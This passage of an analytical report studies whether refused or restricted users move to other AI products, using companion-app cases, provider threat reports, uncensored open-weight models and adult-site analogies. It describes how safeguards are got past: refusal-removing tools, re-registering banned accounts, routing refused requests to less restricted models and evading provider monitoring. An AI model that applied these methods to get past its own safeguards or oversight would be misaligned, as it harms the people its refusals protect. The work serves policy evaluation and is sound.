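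These results don't isolate the restrictions that resemble refusals. Do and colleagues compared events by features, such as whether users lost something that sustained the relationship, and not by type. Events with such a loss brought a 45.6% larger rise in the odds of suicidal expression than events without one. Those events included all five of the narrower restrictions but also every shutdown, and the shutdowns could account for most of the larger effect. The researchers also included an event only if there was a documented negative reaction, unless people lost the companion entirely, so a restriction that users quietly accepted would be missing.

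Distress is also a poor guide to displacement. An upset user may keep using the product, give up on such products or switch to another, and one who finds a satisfactory replacement may no longer post about the old product. After its initial rise, stress declined by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. Do and colleagues suggest that such declines could reflect people adjusting, losing interest or moving to another platform. The study tracked daily averages for whole communities, partly to protect privacy, so its data can't show whether users became calmer or stopped posting. Researchers could learn more by checking whether accounts that used to post about one companion app began to post about another, but they would have to follow individuals in a sensitive setting.

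The paper's clearest sign of users moving to other platforms comes from earlier research on Soulmate. Banks collected written responses from 58 users around the time Soulmate shut down. Many described the loss as a death, and participants often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. We could infer little about refusals from the proportion who tried, because Soulmate closed completely and the respondents were a small group who cared enough to reply.

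### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, under safety and regulatory pressure. This change resembles a refusal more than Italy's ban or Character.AI's age limit does, because users lost one kind of activity but kept their companion and conversation history. Do and colleagues, however, class it as the loss of a feature.

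Research that Do and colleagues summarize found that some users no longer regarded their AI companion as the same individual after a restriction, and mourned it. This matters for displacement because accumulated history usually discourages people from switching. If a restriction makes the companion seem like a different individual, that history loses much of its value, and users have less reason to stay. A refusal to write a fake review would not have this effect.

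Evidence of where Replika's users went is anecdotal. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found a group of posts about missing features and moving between platforms. The posts came from ten communities, including several for Replika users and one for Paradot, another companion app. One Paradot user explained what it did better than Replika, and in another post a user asked for a good alternative. Such posts show that users compared products and told each other about them, but not how many followed the advice or whether the removal of erotic role-play was the reason.

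Replika's own count of departures wouldn't settle this either, because someone could stay for ordinary conversation and take the erotic role-play to Paradot.

### China's rule on emotional dependence

China's restriction covered many companies at once. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that rules banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships" took effect on July 15, 2026. On the same day, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the features in their large chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that let people create companions with their own personalities and voices.

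A market-wide rule should drive fewer users to other products than one company's decision, because the nearest competitors must also comply. It also makes the usual comparisons harder, since Qwen can't serve as a control for Doubao when both withdrew the same feature on the same day.

Doubao's users had until October 15 to transfer their companions to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before Doubao deleted them. This let ByteDance count transfers directly, which most providers can't do. But a transfer is weak evidence that the activity continued, because a user may move a companion only to save it from deletion and never talk to it again. Sixth Tone found that users also doubted whether the transferred companions would be the same, since the two apps' servers aren't connected.

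Doubao's total usage would reveal little, because it had 382 million monthly users by June 2026. If a million people had stopped visiting because they lost a companion, that total would have fallen by less than 0.3%. The last published number of custom companions, more than 8 million, dates from May 2024, when Doubao had only 26 million users.

One user, whom Sixth Tone identifies only by the surname Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a companion modeled on a former boyfriend. Chen transferred it to Maoxiang and paid to create a version on another platform, but neither felt the same. Chen would gladly pay to have the original back.

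A person like Chen appears as a new arrival at two products. Suppose 100 people lose their companions. 60 transfer them to Maoxiang and 30 create new ones elsewhere, including 20 who do both. Adding up the arrivals gives 90, but only 70 people have moved. If most of them give up the replacement within a month, perhaps out of disappointment, a count of first-week arrivals will greatly overstate how much of the activity survived.

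## Reports on misuse and less restricted models

Few people want to use AI for fraud, propaganda or hacking, and those who do may react to a refusal differently from someone who wants a romantic role-play. Many have money or a job at stake, and some work in teams. Most public evidence about them comes from threat reports, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe misuse they have found and stopped. Many cases involve more than one AI model, but only a few show someone moving to another model because of a refusal or a ban.

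### Several models for different jobs

Most of these actors use different models for different tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for invented daters. A small model from another company suggested replies for real people the studio paid to take part, and an image model made the profile pictures. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the studio chose the other models because Claude refused. If Anthropic's usage figures included these messages, banning the studio would have lowered those figures by almost 170,000 messages a day.

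OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar division of labor in "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, Google found a China-linked hacking group using Gemini and other AI tools to gather information about individuals. Both groups used more than one AI tool, so they could easily take a refused request elsewhere, but the cases don't show them doing so.

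Some cases show only that an actor knew of an alternative model. One group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT about automating phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group went ahead or which model it used.

### Moves after a refusal or a ban

Anthropic's clearest case of displacement is a platform built to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its developers built it this way because they knew that blocked requests bothered these customers. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic linked the request to the platform. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists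 intended harm.

If the platform diverts all such requests to another model, they disappear from Anthropic's log even though the scientists are still asking for the same things. This can happen without the scientists reacting to a refusal, and they may not know which model answered.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. OpenAI reports that large scam centers also very often try to restart after a disruption. When Anthropic banned thousands of accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second group of accounts. These cases are circumvention rather than displacement, because the requests still go to the same product, but from different accounts.

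In another biology case, a researcher planned bird flu experiments over several weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic concludes that the filters on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones, which gave only limited help. But Anthropic reports no blocked attempts on the stronger models, so the researcher may have had another reason for the choice, such as price. If the filters were the reason, the researcher's requests would appear in a count across all of Anthropic's models but not in a count for the stronger models alone.

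It is harder to show that an actor moved from one company to another after a ban. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called "A2Z" in 2024, and Anthropic exposed an operation by the same actor in 2025. OpenAI presents this as an example of how actors "hop between models". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) instead suggests that the actor was using both companies' tools. The order in which the companies found the activity doesn't show which account is right, because the actor could have used both companies from the beginning. Account opening dates and the number of requests from each account before and after the first ban would be better evidence.

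The Stop News case shows why it helps to look at what an actor publishes. Before OpenAI first reported on Stop News in October 2024, the operation had generated unusually many images with OpenAI's models. When it returned, it rarely asked for images. OpenAI couldn't have known from its own records whether the operation was making them elsewhere. But OpenAI cites VIGINUM, a French agency, which found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. This counts against the idea that the operation moved its image production to another model. However, it was also posting videos with an AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with other companies' tools, so some of the effort may have shifted to video.

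### The supply of less restricted models

A less restricted model is one that fulfills requests the model under study refuses. It may be an ordinary commercial model with looser rules, or an open-weight model altered to stop it from refusing. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 altered models and five originals on 50 unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or help with crimes. The originals complied with 19.2% on average and the altered models with 80.0%. A user who switches to an altered model is therefore much more likely to get an answer, though the answer may still be poor.

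*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people published 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026. The compressed copies are easier to run on home computers. There are more than two of them for each original on average, so a model usually remains available after the original is taken down.

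Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a new tool automated the work in late 2025. The number of new applications built on uncensored models had already begun to climb faster in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that growth in applications depends more on ease of use than on the number of models. If ease of use also matters more to people whom a chatbot has refused, one model that is easy to install and run could attract more of them than hundreds that are difficult to run.

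10a Labs found 1,643 applications in public code collections and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots. These percentages describe published software, which may have no users, so they don't measure what people do with it. The researchers used a language model to sort the applications and didn't check its accuracy against human judgments.

Some companies sell access to uncensored models, so customers don't need to install anything. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including versions of GPT and Claude and others that it markets as uncensored. It commissioned one of these uncensored models, which reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the time. If Claude refuses a request there, the customer can choose another model without opening a new account. Venice could measure displacement between its own models by counting how often customers switch after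 a refusal. But few large services offered uncensored models when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025, and OpenRouter had only one among its 529 models.

### Why downloads do not count displaced attempts

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models from Hugging Face up to September 9, 2025. By then, one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The count covers 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models, although 837 of them had no download figures. Sokhansanj found the repositories by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", so some of the downloads may come from people who wanted to write fiction rather than avoid refusals.

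Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Someone who installs a model on a second computer adds another download, and a rented server may fetch it again every time it starts. On the other hand, a single download can supply an application with thousands of users. To get from downloads to displaced attempts, an analyst would need three more numbers:

*displaced attempts = downloads × u × q × k*

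Here *u* is the number of users per download, *q* is the share of those users who came because another product refused them, and *k* is the number of attempts each of them moved to this model. Suppose the model has 10,000 downloads. If *u* is 0.1, *q* is 5% and *k* is 20, then 50 people moved 1,000 attempts. If *u* is 0.5, *q* is 40% and *k* is 200, then the same 10,000 downloads correspond to 2,000 people who moved 400,000 attempts.

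Developers can't measure how people use these models, because people can run them offline on their own computers. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The evidence of how people use them is anecdotal. On a cybercrime forum, for example, someone asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. The exchange shows how someone who wants an alternative can learn of one, but not whether that person used it.

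### Civitai's ban on models of real people

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that in May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models designed to depict real people. Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. People had used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent.

According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users responded to the ban by downloading the models from Civitai and uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face in an organized effort to preserve them. The ban therefore moved part of the supply to another site.

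It is less clear how many users moved. A few volunteers could have uploaded all 5,000 models, and many may have had no users afterward. Someone who had already downloaded a model could keep making images on their own computer without visiting either site. Civitai would lose a visitor without Hugging Face gaining one, so an analyst comparing their traffic would wrongly conclude that the person had stopped making images.

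The timing is also unclear because Civitai tightened its rules in stages. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes an earlier change that stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. Some users may have left after that change but before the ban.

Similar tools were still easy to find a year later. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes a test in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass safeguards. The test shows that alternatives existed in July 2026, but not that Civitai's former users had adopted them.

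### When an alternative changes

Providers of alternative models can also restrict them, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. According to WYSU, early research shows that leaving out material about making biological weapons can reduce how often a model gives harmful information. Tools that remove a model's trained refusals can't restore knowledge it never acquired, although someone could later train it on the omitted material.

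A model restricted in this way can still attract displaced users if it is better than its predecessor. Suppose a company's old model scores 40% on a hacking test, and its new one would have scored 80% but scores 60% because the company left out material about cyberattacks. Someone who turns to the new model after a refusal elsewhere gets more help than the old model would have given, so displacement to the company could rise after the release.

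Users can't be sure that a product runs the model it advertises. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Requests from someone who left Claude for Kimi could therefore have appeared in Anthropic's records as traffic from Moonshot's accounts.

### Who appears in a threat report

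Investigators can describe only the actors they catch. They don't see people who gave up after a refusal, and they rarely see people who left for a model on their own computer. Suppose provider A refuses 1,000 people who want help with fraud, all of whom make the same number of attempts. The table gives two possible outcomes:

| | Most people stop | Most people move |
|---|---|---|
| Stop asking any AI product | 900 | 100 |
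| Move to another product | 60 | 860 |
| Continue at A in disguise | 40 | 40 |
| Caught at A | 20 | 20 |
| Caught at A and found to use other models too | 10 | 10 |

A's threat report would be the same in both cases, listing 20 actors, ten of whom used several models. If those ten had always used other models and moved nothing, the displacement rate would be 60 / 960, or 6%, in the first case and 860 / 960, or 90%, in the second.

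Actors who use several products are also more likely to appear in a report. If two companies each independently catch one in five offenders, someone who uses only one product has a 20% chance of being caught, and someone who uses both has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>). Tips between companies can widen the gap. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI told it about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Companies then choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

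Larger samples of banned accounts have the same problem. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of data on 832 accounts, reports that the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. The firm suggests criminals had moved to more serious uses. But the figure would also have fallen if people who write phishing messages had switched to other models, or if Anthropic had caught fewer of them. The firm also warns that skilled actors may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

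Other sources can reveal some of what a provider misses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini records and on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated. An investigator who starts from a victim's computer may find traces of any company's model, or of one the attacker ran privately. These investigations still leave out people who never carried out an attack.

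Companies could learn more by following every actor they ban in a given month, not just those who reappear in striking cases. If 100 actors lost their accounts and other companies recognized 30 of them within six months, at least 30 would have used another product after the ban. Comparing their activity there before and after the ban would show how much of it was new. The other 70 might have stopped, escaped recognition or switched to a model running on their own computers.

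## Displacement measured at search engines and adult websites

AI companies rarely know what people do on other companies' products after being refused. Researchers who study adult websites have been able to track the same people's visits to competing sites before and after some of those sites blocked them. Google and Pornhub warn people who search for child sexual abuse material, and studies of these warnings measured what people did next, but only on the same service. Most AI studies have neither kind of evidence.

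### Following the same people across competing sites

Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages, for example with an identity document. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, including adults. Two of its biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. Pornhub identified visitors' locations by their IP addresses, so people could get around the block with a VPN.

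Brown and colleagues studied these blocks with data from Comscore, a company that rewards volunteers for installing software that records their browsing. The data cover 554,866 computers and phones between January 2022 and December 2024, including visits to more than 200,000 adult sites. They are panel data, meaning repeated measurements of the same devices. Comscore assigns each device to the place where its owner lives, so if a Texan uses a VPN to appear to be in Canada, the visit is still recorded and counted under Texas.

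The researchers used a stacked difference-in-differences design. For each of 15 states, they compared devices there with devices in states that had no block during the same 25 weeks, from 16 weeks before the state's block to eight weeks after it. They then combined ("stacked") the 15 comparisons into one estimate. In simplified form, the equation for each comparison is

*minutes<sub>i,t</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + Σ<sub>τ</sub> β<sub>τ</sub> · B<sub>i,t,τ</sub> + error*

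Here *α<sub>i</sub>* is the time device *i* usually spends on a site each week, and *γ<sub>t</sub>* captures whatever affected all devices in week *t*. *B* is 1 if the device is in the newly blocked state and week *t* is *τ* weeks after the block, and 0 otherwise. *β<sub>τ</sub>* is the effect of the block after *τ* weeks. It should be close to zero for the weeks before the block, and it was for Pornhub.

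Stacking keeps states that were already blocked from serving as comparisons for states blocked later, which a simpler analysis might have allowed. For example, people in Utah, which lost Pornhub in May 2023, might have been gradually returning through VPNs when Texas lost it in March 2024. If time on Pornhub fell by 10 minutes in Texas and rose by 3 in Utah, the estimate for Texas would be −13 minutes, although Texans had cut their time by only 10. Brown and colleagues also dated each event from Pornhub's block, not from the law, which in Texas took effect almost six months earlier.

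### Where 100 hours went

For their main result, the researchers sorted the 25 most popular adult sites into those that restricted access and those that didn't. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on these sites, measured in the second month after a block:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that never restricted access | 50 | 60 |
| Restricting sites, without a VPN | 50 | 0 |
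| Restricting sites, through a VPN | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

Ten hours of use moved from restricting sites to open ones, and another ten stopped altogether. The displacement rate is the share of the activity leaving the restricting sites that reappeared at a competitor, which here is 10 / 20, or 50%. The VPN hours don't count toward it because those people were still using the same sites.

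Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. The study found no meaningful movement to obscure sites outside the top 25, which fits the idea from criminology that people turn first to what they already know.

The ten hours count as "ended" only because people no longer spent them on adult websites. Time on TikTok and Reddit, which also carry some adult content, appeared to rise, but the estimates were imprecise. The changes at TikTok, Reddit and X added up to less than half of the reduction. If five of the ten hours had moved to these platforms, the displacement rate would be 15 / 20, or 75%.

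Total time across all adult sites, not just the top 25, fell by 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 11%). In the first month the fall was about 3%, so a study that had stopped after four weeks would have found less than half the later effect. The data end about two months after each block, so they can't show whether the reduction lasted.

### What a restricting site's own logs would show

If the restricting sites had tried to measure the effect from their own logs, sorting visits by IP address location, they would have seen traffic from the blocked states drop from 50 hours to zero. An analyst who took this as the effect of the law would have reported a reduction of 50 hours, when the true reduction was 10.

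The logs would still include the 30 VPN hours, but as visits from other states or countries. If the analyst added up all locations, the apparent loss would shrink to 20 hours. But the logs wouldn't include the ten hours that moved to competitors, so the analyst couldn't correct the loss from 20 hours to 10 without outside data.

Comparing the blocked state with an open one could make the error worse. If all 30 VPN hours appeared to come from the open state, its measured traffic would rise by 30, and a difference-in-differences estimate would be −50 − 30 = −80. The open state would be a contaminated control, even though nobody had moved there. An AI provider that closed its product to one country would face the same problem.

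### How certain the split is

Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in blocked states still spent on restricting sites, because they had no direct record of it. At Pornhub, weekly time per device fell by 0.76 minutes from 1.40, leaving 46%. Some of the remaining time may come from people viewing the block notice, or from devices that the researchers assigned to the wrong state, since some of Comscore's market areas cross state borders. When they kept only areas with more than 80% of their population in one state, about 40% of the time on Pornhub remained.

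The VPN figure is less certain for the other restricting sites. People had spent 0.99 minutes a week on these sites, and the paper's totals imply that this time fell by only about 0.22 minutes. These sites therefore account for more than half of the 30 hours. Some of them admit visitors after an age check, and the method counts those visits as circumvention too. The researchers consider such visits unimportant because Pornhub dominated this group, but Pornhub accounted for only 59% of the group's time.

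They also classified sites partly by checking what was accessible in May 2026, long after the data end. A site that began to restrict access in 2025 could therefore count as restricting access in 2023, and ordinary visits to it would look like VPN use. The figure for browsing that ended, ten hours, doesn't depend on this classification, because it comes from total time on all 25 sites.

About 87% of the panel's devices are desktop or laptop computers, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The software also doesn't record private browsing windows, which many people use for adult sites. Missing this browsing would bias the estimates only if the blocks had changed how often people browse privately. As a partial check, the researchers looked at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, and found no increase in its use.

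The laws were meant for minors, but all the panelists are adults, so the evidence about minors is indirect, and it is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their time less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But time fell more on computers in households with children than in those without. In every group the researchers examined, total time fell by 15% or less.

### Why the Google percentages cannot be netted

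*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws through Google searches. It used a form of synthetic control, which builds a comparison from other states, to estimate what searches would have been without the laws. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, while those for XVideos were 48.1% higher and those for VPNs 23.6% higher.

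The first two numbers cannot be added to show that searches for adult sites fell by just 3%, because they are percentages of different amounts. They come from Google Trends, a public tool that reports relative interest instead of counts. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100. In this study, 100 stands for each term's own busiest week, so a point for Pornhub represents a different number of searches from a point for XVideos.

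An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos before the laws. Suppose there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 300 | 147 | −153 |
| XVideos | 100 | 148 | +48 |
| Both | 400 | 295 | −105 |

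The total falls by 26%, not 3%. The gain at XVideos offsets a little less than a third of the loss at Pornhub, which matches the researchers' rough estimate that the net reduction was about two thirds of the direct fall.

Even this corrected figure doesn't measure how much less people visited adult sites. The two sites receive only about 40% of visits to adult sites, and people can reach a site without searching for it. The rise in VPN searches can't be converted into visits and added to the figure, because one VPN search may lead to a hundred visits or to none. Google also locates searches by IP address, so if someone in Texas searches for Pornhub through a VPN, the search counts toward another state or country. In the panel data, an analyst who allowed for movement to competitors but missed VPN use would have found a reduction of 50 − 10 = 40 hours, four times the real reduction.

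Search data are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size. Lang and colleagues repeated their analysis with different methods and dates, producing 800 estimates for each search term. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of them, and searches for XVideos rose in 98.6%. The estimates that went the other way all came from analyses that used the day a law passed as the start of the change, rather than the day it took effect.

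In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed available to adults who proved their age through a state system that revealed little else about them. Searches for Pornhub still fell there by about 35 points on Google's scale, compared with an average of 34 across all the states with laws in effect. Searches for VPNs rose sharply at first but soon fell back, perhaps because people didn't need one. This is only one state, but it suggests that when people can easily switch to a free alternative, a site may lose about as many users to an inconvenience as to a block.

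### A new warning on Google

Google filters child sexual abuse material out of its search results, and since 2013 it has also shown a message above the results when someone appears to be searching for it. The older message mostly told people how to report illegal material. A newer version, introduced in several countries in February 2025, warns of the consequences and puts confidential help first. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google, compared what people did after seeing each message.

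They examined sessions, periods of more or less continuous searching that last from minutes to a day, in which someone had made at least one such search, and measured whether the person made another in the same session. The data included 696,653 sessions from nine countries with the new message and 371,673 from five countries where Google never showed a message. Relative to the comparison countries, the share of sessions with a repeat search fell by 3.8 percentage points, with an interval from 2.6 to 5.0. It fell by 5.6 points when the researchers used only European countries.

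The data covered only about three weeks before the change, which is little evidence that the two groups of countries had been following the same trend. Another check compared languages within the same countries, but it failed because their trends had diverged before the change.

News also distorted the comparison. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician in an abuse case, and many people in Denmark searched for news about it. Google's classifier probably flagged some of these searches. People who wanted only the news had no reason to search for abuse material afterwards, so the repeat rate in the comparison countries fell. This made the new message seem less effective for about two weeks.

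The study compares two messages, so it can't measure the effect of a warning compared with no warning. It also leaves out people who never searched because they had heard about the warnings. Umbach and colleagues point out that a user who gives up after the message looks the same in Google's logs as one who closes the search page and opens Tor.

Records from the help services show a small part of what people did next. People clicked through to a service in 0.73% of sessions. After the change, visits to the services' websites rose by about one a day in Ireland and 33 a day in the United Kingdom. So some people took up the offer of help, but nobody had matching records from other search engines or from Tor.

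### Pornhub's warning and chatbot

In 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning on such searches in the United Kingdom, and in March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed people to a helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 2,178,513 sessions in which a search had triggered the warning. In 82% of them, the warning appeared only once.

Pornhub's 82% can't be compared directly with Google's 3.8 points, which is a change relative to a comparison group. The Pornhub figure is the share of sessions that contained only one such search while the warning was in place, and the researchers had no data from before the warning existed. Some of the searches were ambiguous, and many people might have made only one anyway. If 80% of sessions would have contained a single such search without a warning, the warning changed 2 sessions in 100, compared with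 42 in 100 if only 40% would have.

The 82% is also a share of sessions rather than people. Pornhub identified a session by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so one session could cover weeks or months of visits. Someone who deleted the cookie or used a private window would start a new session. A person who made the same search on five evenings, each time in a new private window, would count as five sessions in which the warning had apparently worked.

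Changes to the chatbot allow a rough comparison. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101% of Pornhub's UK searches triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot active, the share was 0.080%. In July 2023, when Pornhub had temporarily switched the chatbot off, it was 0.088%. This is consistent with a modest effect, but the measurements are a year apart, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before the last one. The shares would also have fallen if people had moved these searches to another site.

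In more than a third of the warned sessions, the user's first action was a search that triggered the warning. People in these sessions usually stayed and watched other videos. This is weak evidence that they didn't immediately leave to look elsewhere, but they could have done so later. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have learned that the material wasn't on Pornhub and gone to another service.

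### A fall at Google but not at Yandex

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, looked for movement between search engines. In 2013, Google and Microsoft removed abuse material from their search results, filtered related searches and began showing warnings. Steel compiled 72 search terms that people used to find such material and tracked their popularity. By mid-2014, these searches had fallen by 67%, while searches for adult pornography stayed steady. Steel credits both companies' measures, but the data on the fall come from Google.

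At Yandex, a Russian search engine that took no similar steps, searches for the same terms stayed level. Steel concludes that the measures caused the fall at Google and that people hadn't simply switched search engines.

The timing complicates this conclusion. The fall began in July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly called on the companies to act, but they didn't announce the new filters and warnings until November. Steel writes that the companies deployed them in the middle of the year, so some may already have been active in July. If none were, the fall began before anyone could have seen a warning.

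Publicity could explain an early fall in searches. The prime minister's appeal made international headlines, and people who searched for this material had reason to fear that someone was watching. The steady searches at Yandex don't rule this out, because many of its users were in Russia, where possessing such material was not a crime, and so had less to fear from a British campaign. The Yandex data are good evidence against a worldwide loss of interest, but they do little to show that the filters and warnings mattered more than the headlines.

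It is also hard for Yandex to serve as both Steel's comparison group, which should be a service that Google's users wouldn't move to, and his test for displacement, which should be one that they would. Yandex's line could stay flat even if publicity led some of its users to stop, as long as a similar number arrived from Google.

Because Yandex is small, a shift of searches there would be easy to detect. Suppose Google lost 670 of 1,000 such searches and Yandex had received 50. If a tenth of the lost searches had moved to Yandex, its count would have more than doubled, to 117. Steel would probably have noticed, so a large shift to Yandex is unlikely. But few Americans used Yandex, and people may have preferred Tor or file-sharing networks, which Steel didn't measure.

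Searchers may also have changed their wording. About a fifth of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014. Someone who switched to a term outside the list would have appeared to stop searching, just as someone who disguises requests for fake reviews appears in a chatbot's log to have stopped asking for them.

### What carries over to AI models

The age checks are probably the better guide to legal requests, such as romantic role-play. Adults who used a VPN to watch Pornhub had little reason to fear punishment, whereas people who search for abuse material risk prison and learn from a warning that the service has noticed them. A refusal might have a similar effect on someone who wants help with a serious crime, but a seller who wants fake reviews is unlikely to fear the police. The fall at Google is therefore not a good reason for a provider to expect most of its refused users to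 give up.

Displacement also depends on how close the substitutes are. XVideos offered much the same free videos as Pornhub, and people already spent half of their time on the top sites at ones that ignored the laws. Another chatbot may be just as close a substitute for someone who wants to write fake reviews, but not for someone who has months of shared history with an AI companion. If competing AI products refuse the same requests, fewer people will find a substitute that helps them.

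VPNs accounted for 30 of the 50 hours at restricting sites, but they can't get around a refusal that a model gives everywhere. Without VPNs, the displacement rate would have been between 20% (10 / 50), if those 30 hours had all ended, and 80% (40 / 50), if they had all moved to open sites. The 50% in the panel data is therefore not a forecast for AI models, where many people would try rephrasing the request first.

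Pornhub's block, like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, removed far more than a single refusal does. Google's warning resembles discouragement, but filtering the results beneath it is more like a refusal. Because Google filtered the results under both messages, the 3.8 points measure the effect of better wording when a service already withholds what the person wants. A provider that reworded its refusals could expect a similar effect, though not necessarily of the same size.

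Brown and colleagues' method would carry over most easily to products with a single purpose. Researchers can infer roughly what someone wants from a visit to a companion site, as they can with an adult site. But people use ChatGPT for many purposes, so browsing records would show that someone moved there from Claude but not whether they went on to request fake reviews. Researchers would need the conversations themselves to find that out. If one in 500 devices were used to request fake reviews, even a panel as large as Comscore's would include only about 1,100 such devices.

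## Judging a safety measure when users can leave

A company that trains its model to refuse requests for fake reviews may want to stop its own model from helping, have fewer people try to produce them anywhere, or reduce the overall harm they do. Refusals can achieve one of these goals and not another, so a company that says its refusals worked should say which goal it means.

### Three standards of success

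Suppose provider A receives 100,000 requests for fake reviews a week and fulfills half of them. After new training, it receives 60,000 and fulfills 10%. Of the 40,000 missing attempts, 30,000 have moved to provider B, which fulfills 90% of them, and 10,000 have stopped. If every fulfilled request does the same harm, the three standards give these results:

| Standard | What to count | Before | After | Change |
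|---|---|---|---|---|
| A no longer helps | Requests that A fulfills | 50,000 | 6,000 | −88% |
| Fewer attempts | Attempts at A and B | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| Less harm | Requests that A and B fulfill | 50,000 | 33,000 | −34% |

A's own log shows a 40% fall in attempts, which doesn't match any of the three results.

Showing that A helps less is easiest, because the result doesn't depend on where users go. Testers can send the same requests to the old and new models, and reviewers can check a sample of recent answers. The sample is necessary because users who have learned to disguise their requests may get more help than the testers do.

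To show that fewer people attempt the activity, A needs evidence from outside its product, such as records that follow the same people across several products. Satisfaction ratings, votes between two answers and the RAW estimates don't cover what users do after they leave.

Evidence about harm has to cover what people do with the answers. A count of fake reviews on shopping sites would include reviews that sellers wrote by hand after an AI system refused to help, and these don't appear in any AI company's logs. But the count would also fall if the sites got better at removing fake reviews.

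### Calculating total harm

The harm that people do with AI answers is a sum over providers:

*total harm = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> · f<sub>j</sub> · h<sub>j</sub>*

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the number of attempts at provider *j*, *f<sub>j</sub>* is the share it fulfills, and *h<sub>j</sub>* is the average harm per fulfilled request. With *h* = 1 everywhere, the example gives

*before: 100,000 × 0.5 = 50,000*

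*after: 60,000 × 0.1 + 30,000 × 0.9 = 33,000*

Harm falls by about a third even though the displacement rate is 75%. To see why, assume that A used to fulfill half of the requests in each group:

| Attempts that | Number | Fulfilled before | Fulfilled after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at A | 60,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | −24,000 |
| Moved to B | 30,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 | +12,000 |
| Stopped | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
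| Total | 100,000 | 50,000 | 33,000 | −17,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from people who still ask system A and no longer get what they want, and these people don't contribute to the fall in attempts. The people who moved to system B get more help than before, because B refuses less than A ever did.

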